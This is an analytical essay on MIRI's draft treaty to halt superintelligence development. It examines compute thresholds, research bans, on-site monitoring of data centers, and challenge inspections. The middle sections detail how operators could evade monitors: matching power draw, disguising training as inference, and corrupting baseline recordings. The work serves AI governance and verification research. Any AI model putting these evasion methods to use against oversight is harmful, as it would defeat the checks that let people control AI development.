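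The MIRI analyst and Shah both made predictions about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The MIRI analyst expected that by 29 September 2026 someone would match its score on the index with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, while Shah expected about 3 × 10²³. Both figures are well below MIRI's ban, and 16 H100s could perform that much computation in about five to seven months. Although they disagreed about the method, both expected that the limit would soon permit training a model that scored as well as one that had exceeded it almost fourfold a year earlier.

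Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The table shows how each central estimate would affect the limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Yearly saving | Equivalent limit after one year | After two years | Falls below one H100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
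| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.7 | 0.4 | 19 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.6 | 0.2 | 14 months |
| MIRI, catch-up | 20-fold | 0.8 | 0.04 | 11 months |

This uncertainty would make it hard for the Technical Body to adjust the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. After one year of unrestrained progress, the new figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10²² to 5 × 10²³ FLOP on Epoch AI's interval. A threshold at the high end might permit a dangerous model, while one at the low end would ban nearly all the medium-sized training that the draft is meant to allow.

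### Would progress be as fast during a halt?

These rates may overstate how quickly the limits would weaken. MIRI's twentyfold estimate concerns how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing ability with less computation. This is fast partly because they can train small models on the answers of large ones. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of its training computation. During a halt, nobody could lawfully train a more capable large model to copy. A violator could use this technique to approach the best existing models, but it would be much less helpful for surpassing them, which building superintelligence requires.

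Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than the older LSTM design in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from applying a few ideas at ever larger scale, which a cap on training would stop. This evidence is limited because the researchers had to extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude to reach 10²³ FLOP, which is still below the level MIRI would ban.

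Post-training could weaken the limits faster than the estimates imply. The available figures mostly leave it out because developers seldom publish how much computation it takes. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it took less than a tenth as much computation as pre-training for the vast majority of the models studied. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, a tenth would be 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about seven months. A small cluster could therefore probably do as much post-training as a commercial developer normally does, and would benefit from any improvement in the methods.

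### Restrictions on research

If algorithms keep improving, no fixed limit on chips or FLOP will stay effective for long, so Article VIII would restrict the research behind the improvements. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden gains, because a single discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. They estimate that the transformer gave a 7.2-fold saving in compute. Regulators would have time to respond to steady gains but might get little warning of a sudden one. Someone might also develop a different kind of AI that needs few chips, and tracking chips would be of little use against it.

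The article would restrict four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computation it needs
- training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The list includes more efficient chips because they use less electricity for the same work, which would make a secret data center easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. A division of the Technical Body would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "banned" research, which they would have to prevent. Governments could not fund,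 publish, teach or host banned research.

The boundary between restricted and permitted research would be hard to draw. A chemist who finds a way to train a model of molecules with less computing power may have found a method that also works for language models. The draft leaves such cases to the research division, where each member country would have a representative. The Director-General's 30-day emergency power over the chip limit would also cover this boundary.

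The second item on the list covers training spread over many small sites, each of which might hold too few chips to require registration. Kryć, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish one developer using several clusters from a community whose members contribute their own machines, two cases that policy debates often confuse. They warn that such methods increase the risk of "compute structuring", or arranging hardware to stay under a legal limit. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends countermeasures such as rewards and protection for whistleblowers, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Memory limits would help because large models need a lot of memory.

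Article IX sets out how governments would check the research ban. Each would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

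A large secret program would need many of the few critical researchers, and intelligence agencies would probably notice if they disappeared from public work. The team concedes that a handful of people with ordinary computers could look for a new kind of AI without attracting attention. Interviews and employment records are therefore weakest against the same research that chip tracking misses. Verification remains unsettled in MIRI's later work. A 2026 workshop paper by its researchers catalogs 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some of these methods are not ready for use, and others may prove undesirable.

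The United States has restricted research before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing or teaching AI methods would probably face the same challenge, and would affect far more people. Governments could use incentives as well as penalties. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills, and AI researchers who lost their jobs under a halt might need something similar.

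Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research but call it necessary. Their reasoning is sound if the aim is a halt lasting decades, because even threefold annual progress would exhaust the chip limit within three years. At that rate, a pause of a year or two might work without the research ban, but it probably would not if progress were twentyfold a year.

### Objections to counting FLOP

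Researchers argued over compute thresholds before MIRI published its draft. Scher and colleagues cite 2024 papers by Hooker and by Heim and Koessler on whether FLOP thresholds are appropriate, but do not discuss the question in full. They defend the thresholds on the grounds that, before training starts, regulators can estimate a run's FLOP but not the model's abilities. This is a good reason to use FLOP to trigger inspections, but it gives less support to any particular number, which is why the draft lets the Technical Body change the thresholds.

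One reader thought the chip limit was stricter than necessary. At 50 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest runs at the time, and none of those runs had caused a catastrophe. The reader suggested a limit of about 64 chips, which would keep a violator about 50 years away from the most advanced models even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms. But without a research ban, a tenfold improvement would take about two years at the draft's rate of algorithmic progress and nine months at MIRI's newer rate. The larger limit is therefore reasonable only if one trusts the research ban more than MIRI's team does.

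A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds thinks 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough to build superintelligence with the right method. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter concluded that a plan should not depend on one. On this view, the only defense is to keep anyone from discovering the method. That makes the research restrictions more important than the FLOP limits, although the restrictions are harder to verify.

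A limit on training may also fail to cover gains from running a finished model for longer. OpenAI's o-series models, for example, improve their answers by using more computation on each question. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan relies on a pattern of development that may already be changing. In August 2026, MIRI published a fellowship project on this trend and what it could mean for AI governance.

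Article IV of the draft limits only computation that changes a model's parameters, so a company could run an existing model for as long as it liked without passing a FLOP limit, although the notes to Article VIII would ban research into better inference methods. In August 2025 MIRI's team judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence just by running. If a model that could do so were built before an agreement took effect, capping new training would not contain it, and inspectors would also have to check what work it was doing.

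## Monitoring chip use in MIRI's draft agreement

The chips in a large declared facility could carry out a banned training run within days, so Article VII of MIRI's draft requires each country to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at every declared cluster. The Technical Body would choose the methods. The options listed in the article are resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, controls built into the chips, operators' declarations of what they run, and repeat runs of declared work. If the body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch off the chips.

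Governments already station inspectors inside private businesses. Scher and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and to American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate unless federal inspectors are present. The International Atomic Energy Agency supplements its visits with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Seals and cameras suit uranium because anyone who diverts it has to move it, whereas a chip can switch from serving customers to training a model without being moved.

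### What inspectors could learn at one data center

A company might keep 10,000 H100s in a declared facility and report that they only serve DeepSeek's V3 to customers. That work would be legal because V3 existed before the agreement. However, the same chips could exceed the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in less than three hours and the general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day.

Article VII sets no numerical threshold for the assurance it requires, but the draft's allowance of 16 unsupervised H100-equivalents for anyone suggests one. Hidden work that fits on 16 chips gives the company little that it could not have elsewhere. Sixteen chips are 0.16 percent of this facility, so inspectors would ideally account for the other 99.84 percent.

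Inspectors would first compare the chips' serial numbers with the register and seal the cabinets, and cameras would show whether anyone opened one. The inspectors could then conclude that all 10,000 chips were present, but they would not know what the chips were computing.

A meter on the building's supply cable shows how much electricity the chips use. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so inspectors can check the meter against measurements of the cooling system. If the two disagreed, inspectors could suspect a second power line. If both stayed near the idle level all night, inspectors could conclude that no large training run had taken place that night.

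Power readings would be much less informative on a busy day, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that it depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where the data sits and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the rest for hidden work, and the total will still look consistent with the declared work.

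Kimpson and colleagues measured these variations on Nvidia A100 chips. They calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter could miss, as a fraction of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. In the worst case the fraction was 1.16. It can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41. The figure fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions, when inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known operating conditions. The table applies these fractions to the company's 10,000 H100s, which assumes that they carry over from the A100.

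| Hidden work, as a fraction of capacity | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (worst case) | 2.4 hours | 1 day |
| 0.41 (matched energy) | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 0.059 (tightest restrictions) | 2 days | 20 days |

Even the best result leaves about 37 times as much hidden capacity as 16 unsupervised chips. The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter cannot confirm.

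Customers' questions and the answers to them travel over the data center's outside connections. If the chips were busy while few answers left, the inspectors would have reason to ask why. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would record this traffic without revealing it. The device would compute a hash of the data on each link, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would keep only the hashes and could later pick some at random, for which the company would have to produce matching data. If the company had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it.

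This device was only a design in June 2026. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The device is meant to keep anyone from secretly sending the results of hidden training out of the building. It would not directly prevent the training itself, which the draft bans, so it does less than a halt requires.

The company would also hand over a log of what its chips had done. Inspectors could check whether the chip time not accounted for in the log would be enough for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), calls this method compute accounting. Ten thousand chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If verified work accounted for 99 percent of them, 2,400 chip-hours a day would remain. A run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 28,000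 chip-hours, so the company could complete one in 12 days.

To verify the log, inspectors would re-run a sample of the work and compare the results. Even if the log is accurate, the results may not match exactly, because a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method that holds the random choices fixed and estimates how likely the declared model was to produce each token. The checks run on separate servers, so they do not slow the service for customers. If the sample passed, inspectors would have good evidence that customers were getting answers from V3 and not from a retrained version.

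By the end, the inspectors could be fairly sure that the chips were present and that the declared work had happened. Some chip time would remain unexplained. If the Technical Body decided that too much was unexplained, the company would have to switch off the chips, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. But the United States or China could apparently veto such an order for its own data centers.

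### Why training needs faster connections

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. In the forward pass of each training step, the model processes some data. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as many FLOP, the chips calculate how to change each parameter. They then update the parameters. In a large run, thousands of chips each handle part of the data and have to combine their proposed changes about once a second. For a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters, one full set of changes takes up 200 gigabytes.

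Inference needs only the forward pass, and the chips send out little except text. Cankaya and colleagues use a figure of about 200 bytes of overhead per token. At that rate, a group of chips generating 100,000 tokens a second sends out 0.02 gigabytes a second.

Scher and Thiergart would distinguish running AI models from training them by limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. If the outside link carried one gigabit per second, the text traffic from running a model would use 16 percent of it, while a single set of parameter changes from training would take 27 minutes to send. A training run spread over many groups would spend nearly all its time waiting for data. Inspectors would have to control the cables and switches but would not need to see any code. Article VII would let the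 Technical Body impose such limits. The body could also restrict the precision of the arithmetic to keep a data center that does other work from running AI.

The slow links between groups would not stop a group from training on its own. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, 128 H100s need about nine days to reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP and three months to reach 10²⁴. The company's data center would in effect become 78 smaller ones, each able to break the post-training limit. Groups of 16 would meet the draft's standard, but they might not have enough memory for the largest models.

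Training methods that communicate less would also weaken the test. DeepMind's method, which needs about one hundredth of the usual bandwidth, would cut the delay per step from 27 minutes to 16 seconds. On a link of 25 gigabits per second, the speed the draft uses to define a cluster, the delay would be less than a second. The links therefore have to be much slower than that, and may have to be slower still if these methods improve.

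### The electrical signature of training

Training also makes a data center's power use rise and fall with each step, because chips use a lot of electricity while they compute and less while they exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research to track this pattern as it speeds up and slows down. They tested it on simulated readings from a facility-wide power meter. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, it detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

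Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the work done at each step defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute readings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed for an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent. The company would need between two and four days for a run that would otherwise take a little over one.

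These results are less useful for detecting a small training run. Kimpson and colleagues compared a facility that mainly trained with one that mainly did inference, and both ran eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. A company that hid a modest run beside a large inference service would look much like the study's inference facility. It could reach the post-training limit in 12 days with one percent of its chips.

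Sensors on individual chips can find smaller jobs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From five seconds of current, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The update at the end of each step was the clearest sign of training, probably because memory speed limits the update, so the chip draws less power.

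They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the program on each disguise after training it on the others, and it caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the four. The fourth disguise adjusts only a small set of added parameters and hides those updates among long stretches of inference. The program caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule that checks for the brief dip in power during an update.

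Chips also have built-in counters for power, temperature and memory use, which are easier to read. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine types of Nvidia chip, and with 43 to 87 percent accuracy in the hardest disguised cases. Their method would need secure hardware to stop the operator from falsifying the counters. It also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work. At that rate, about 300 of the company's 10,000 chips would look suspicious at any time even if the company was honest. A regulator could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging, but would then miss more training.

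These programs learned from examples of training, so a new disguise may fool them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that differed from it. On one H200, this method detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, with a probe on every chip, the inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could reasonably ignore isolated alarms and respond when hundreds of chips raised one together, as would happen during a large training run.

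The recording of permitted work is the weak point. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would not have noticed. A minute and a half of cheating during the recording could therefore hide that kind of training from the monitor. Resident inspectors could reduce this risk by controlling what the chips run at that time. The test model had only 168 million parameters, so the method still needs a trial on models like V3.

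### Reinforcement learning and long-running inference

Reinforcement learning makes training look more like inference. The model generates many attempts at a problem. A program or another model scores them, and an update then changes the parameters. Generating the attempts is inference, so most of the chips can work over slow connections while a small group with fast connections does the updates.

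The generating chips also need the updated parameters. For the model with 100 billion parameters, sending a full copy over a one-gigabit link takes 27 minutes, so the company could update the chips about 50 times a day. If it changed only a small set of added parameters, it could update them far more often. A limit on bandwidth would slow this kind of training but not prevent it.

Power sensors would face a similar difficulty. Most of the chips would never perform an update, so their sensors would record only inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest disguise comes closest to this situation, but in that case the updates and the inference ran on the same chip. Inspectors would probably have to trace whether the generated text went to customers or to a group of chips that was training a model. Regenerating answers would also help, because a model with changed parameters would give different answers.

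Models that reason for a long time before answering cause a different problem. A model may compute for an hour and send out one page, so inspectors can learn little from the amount of outside traffic about how much work the chips have done. The company could claim that its chips had been reasoning when they had been training. To check, inspectors would have to repeat the hidden reasoning as well as the final answer, which takes about as much computation as the original. Repeating a 1 percent sample of the company's work would occupy roughly 100 chips.

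Some inference could also be dangerous in itself. Scher and colleagues admit that it is much easier to detect the creation of a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing research toward superintelligence. Measuring power or bandwidth would not help, because the chips would be doing ordinary inference. AI companies already monitor requests for help with biological weapons, but the team does not know how complete that monitoring is, or whether it would become less reliable as models improved. The longer a halt is delayed, the harder and more expensive verification becomes, and the team accepts that it might become impossible.

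### How ready the methods are

According to the published assessments, most of the technology needs years of work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states cannot yet verify rules on data center computations but could after five years of serious effort. The report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, such as rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. Its plan requires special verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that all parties have checked and trust to handle secret material.

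*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features in the chips, and two use separate devices that tap the network or measure physical signals such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal workforce. Baker and colleagues expect operators could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, and they recommend pilot programs and deliberate attempts to defeat the systems.

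The study by Baker and colleagues covers AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's draft is much more demanding to monitor, because 10,000 chips can reach its post-training limit in an afternoon. A monitoring system that met the study's aims might still miss a violation that short.

The 2026 experiments answer some of the questions these assessments raised, but on a small scale. The detection studies used one to eight chips at a time, or simulated data. Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology, and the slow links between groups of chips are a good example. They also thought one kind of secure device for monitoring chips could be ready for testing within two years and then added to existing chips.

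If a halt began before better monitoring tools were ready, Scher and colleagues would rely on continuous on-site monitoring or have operators shut down their chips until the tools existed. A strict Technical Body might therefore switch off much of the world's AI capacity at the start, while a lenient one would accept a good deal of unexplained chip time.

### Exposing secrets to inspectors

The inspectors might come from a rival country, and the data center might hold private conversations, a company's most valuable software or military plans. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that lets a state prove its compliance may also make it less secure.

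Article VII would allow more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues recognize that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. The draft would still require proof that their data centers were not doing dangerous AI work, and would leave the Executive Council's members to arrange that proof. This concession may be necessary to get governments to sign, but it would reduce access to the places best suited to a secret state project. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that other countries may see different rules for different sites as unfair.

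Hashes are a more general solution. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator can watch the line that carries the hashes to make sure nothing else reaches the inspectors. A secure facility would check the sampled data without showing it to the inspectors. However, the company would have to store all the hashed traffic for as long as the agreement required, including customers' conversations that thieves or the company's own government might want.

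Scher and Thiergart call trusted computing facilities of this kind "a tall order". If American engineers built one, China might suspect hidden access, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese facility. Harack and colleagues discuss putting such a facility in a neutral place.

Physical sensors reveal less than software would, but they can still expose sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used electromagnetic and other signals from computers to recover a model's parameters, and other work that reconstructed users' text. A slower sensor would probably leak less. Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector lost little accuracy when they kept only one in 256 measurements, so inspectors might not need the fastest equipment.

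The checks might also make companies more secure. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* uses re-running to catch a thief who hides pieces of a model's weights in its ordinary answers. It estimates that the checks would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days. A company that feared espionage could have reason to install such a system even without a treaty.

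### Could the system serve authoritarian ends?

The draft calls for gathering chips at known sites, putting cameras there, tracking AI researchers and developing ways to switch chips off remotely. A government could use much of this to control its citizens or shut down its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of the draft.

The MIRI team replies that the present course is more dangerous. It expects a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the superintelligence obeyed its makers, between one and ten people could hold unprecedented power, and others might be unable to remove them. A halt would give societies time to prepare. The team adds that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts publication of nuclear research. It suggests that several countries should share control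 of the new powers, and that the law should define them narrowly and make their use transparent.

The comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks people could control it. Someone who doubts either point will instead compare the agreement with today's world, in which no international body can inspect every cluster of 17 chips. The existing American powers also offer little reassurance, because critics object to some of them for the same reason.

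The draft would do little about abuse of existing AI models. Its inspectors would look for banned training and research, so a police force that used V3 to read citizens' messages could pass their checks.

Shared control might prevent some abuses. Because the Executive Council decides by consensus, neither the United States nor China could use the remote switches alone, but together they could shut down chips in any other member country. Baker and colleagues also recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. Their other main safeguard is to monitor only very large computing projects, which MIRI's draft could not do without raising its 16-chip limit.

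## Inspection rights and their record in arms control

Monitoring declared facilities cannot reveal undeclared clusters, so Article X of MIRI's draft lets member countries request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Articles XI and XII cover how other countries may respond to a violation, up to the use of force. These rules draw heavily on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, whose record shows how such provisions work when a government is determined to cheat.

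### How a challenge inspection would proceed

Suppose the Japanese government learns that a warehouse in another member country has received 125 unregistered AI servers containing about 1,000 H100s. Japan would give its evidence to the Technical Body and request an inspection. The Executive Council could ask for more information, drop the matter or approve the visit. If it approved, the host country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Meanwhile, other countries could watch the site, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it.

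Watching the exits matters because owners can use any delay to remove or destroy evidence. In June 1991, Iraq kept inspectors out of a military site at Abu Ghraib for three days while it moved uranium enrichment equipment away. The inspectors caught up with the trucks at another base and took photographs while guards fired warning shots. If observers arrived quickly, a day's notice under the draft would probably be too short for an owner to remove 125 servers unseen, but it would be long enough to erase the disks.

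The wait before approval could be longer, because Article X sets no deadline for the Council. A country that first used the dispute procedure in Article XI would have to give the accused government five days to explain itself. In that time, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues shortened this period from the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention and think it might have to be shorter still.

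Inspectors could make at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year at declared bases. Challenge inspections would be at undeclared sites, so they would be useful only if the intelligence behind them was good. If intelligence agencies had narrowed their search to 100 equally suspicious buildings, inspectors would have a one in five chance of visiting the right one within a year. Raising the limit would require the consent of both Council members, even if one of them was under suspicion.

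Both the inspected country and the country requesting the visit would have to approve the inspectors. The Technical Body would keep lists of acceptable inspectors, which should prevent arguments during the 24 hours, but the draft does not rule out a late objection. Syria has used objections to obstruct a key inspector. According to Arab News' *Syria accused of flouting Chemical Weapons Convention at UN*, it refused him a visa and asked international officials to exclude him from their talks, accusing him of a "lack of objectivity and professionalism".

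### Who can block an inspection

Under the draft, every challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, and members do not have to abstain in their own case. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or an ally's. ControlAI's proposed vetoes have the same weakness.

Scher and colleagues modeled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes to stop it. The council has 41 elected members, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), and blocking an inspection takes 31 votes. The state that requested the inspection and the state to be inspected cannot vote.

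| | MIRI's draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Both Council members must approve | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object within 12 hours |
| Access | Within 24 hours of approval | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country |
| Choice of inspectors | Both countries approve the team | The inspected country cannot reject anyone after notice of the visit |
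| Yearly limit | 20 in each country | None |

The draft is better on speed and worse on almost everything that determines whether the visit takes place.

The veto would matter most if one of the two governments were less convinced that superintelligence is dangerous, because that government would have more reason to cheat and could also refuse inspections. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents this situation as plausible, with one government fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other having only enough doubt to hesitate.

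If Washington vetoed the inspection of a large building in Nevada, Beijing would suspect a violation, although the building might contain only ordinary military secrets. The two governments could avoid this by giving each other a fixed number of inspections that neither could veto, as the United States and Russia did under New START. The draft's limit of 20 a year would already protect them from constant intrusion. Armed forces would resist such a rule, but without it either power could block a challenge inspection on its own territory.

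### Intelligence without inspectors

The draft addresses the veto mainly by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, using their own intelligence agencies. The Technical Body would have to give both countries everything it received or produced. Other members could contribute intelligence but would have no duty to spy on non-members.

Members would also promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as satellites, or use deliberate concealment against them. The United States and the Soviet Union made similar promises in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Those promises were easy to understand because satellites stayed in orbit, but the draft's definition also includes "cyber" capabilities. Read literally, it could forbid a data center from expelling Chinese hackers who were checking its compliance. Article X limits the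 protection to activities consistent with international law, but governments disagree about how that law applies to cyber espionage. An annex would have to settle what a company may defend.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that rivals may be unable to gather intelligence inside military facilities, so the draft also relies on employees, contractors, officials and suppliers, who could report a violation to the Technical Body or any member government. Members could not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for reporting, and nondisclosure agreements could not prevent such reports. Other countries would offer them and their families asylum and help them travel safely.

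An American engineer could thus lawfully tell the Chinese government about a secret American cluster. Congress would find that hard to accept, since the same act would normally be espionage. The draft does not offer rewards for such reports. Some governments might see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them. American law has precedents for taking in people with valuable knowledge. A 1949 law allowed up to 100 defectors a year to settle with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists.

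Informants need protection. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear center, gave a British newspaper evidence that Israel had nuclear weapons. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would not protect an informant from his own government.

The Technical Body must keep informants' identities secret, but it must also pass all its information, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a Chinese technician reported a secret Chinese cluster, the report would reach Beijing, and details of the site might identify the source even with the name removed. The draft would protect informants better if the body could withhold such reports from the accused government. An informant could also go straight to a foreign government, which has no duty to share what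 it learns. If a government did punish an informant, the Council would have to agree that it had broken the treaty, so the United States or China could block that finding too.

### How earlier violations came to light

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have had to look for hidden sites since the early 1990s. The table shows roughly how long each activity stayed hidden.

| Activity | Hidden for | Who exposed it | What followed |
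|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 9 years, until 1991 | A defector, foreign intelligence, and inspectors after the Gulf War | Inspectors destroyed the equipment |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | 3 years, until 1992 | Inspectors' samples, then American satellites | North Korea refused an inspection and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | 2 years, until 2002 | An exiled opposition group | Inspections from 2003, air strikes in 2025 and 2026 |
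| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 3 years, until 2009 | American, British and French intelligence | Inspections from 2009, air strikes in 2025 and 2026 |
| Syria's undeclared chemical weapons | 12 years, until 2026 | Inspectors, with a new government's help | The search continues |

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear material it declared at its research center at Tuwaitha. Iraqi scientists did some of their secret nuclear work in other buildings there, but the inspectors lacked the information and practical authority to look in them. They gained both after Iraq lost the 1991 war, when the UN Security Council let them go anywhere in the country. They found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Foreign governments had paid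 more attention to newer methods.

North Korea is the one case in which routine inspection produced the first evidence. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Samples inspectors wiped from equipment at Yongbyon suggested it had done so several times, beginning in 1989. American satellite photographs then showed two places that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of them, its nearest equivalent to a challenge inspection. North Korea called them military sites, refused, and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its reactor for eight years, but the inspectors did not see the waste sites during the dispute.

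The Iranian plants were still under construction when outsiders exposed them. The opposition group revealed Natanz in August 2002, though American intelligence may already have known of it. Iran replied that it did not yet have to declare a plant that contained no nuclear material, which was a defensible reading of its agreement at the time. Inspectors later found that Iran had worked on enrichment in secret for about 18 years. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009, a few days before the American, British and French leaders made it public. Iran had probably learned by then that their intelligence services had found the plant.

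The failure in Iraq led the IAEA to approve the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol declares much more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually on 24 hours' notice. About 140 states have accepted it, but acceptance is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline. Iran applied the protocol from 2003 but stopped in early 2006, around the time construction began at Fordow. MIRI's draft would avoid this gap by making challenge inspections a condition of membership.

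### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, examined the possibility of requesting one after a gas attack in Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018.

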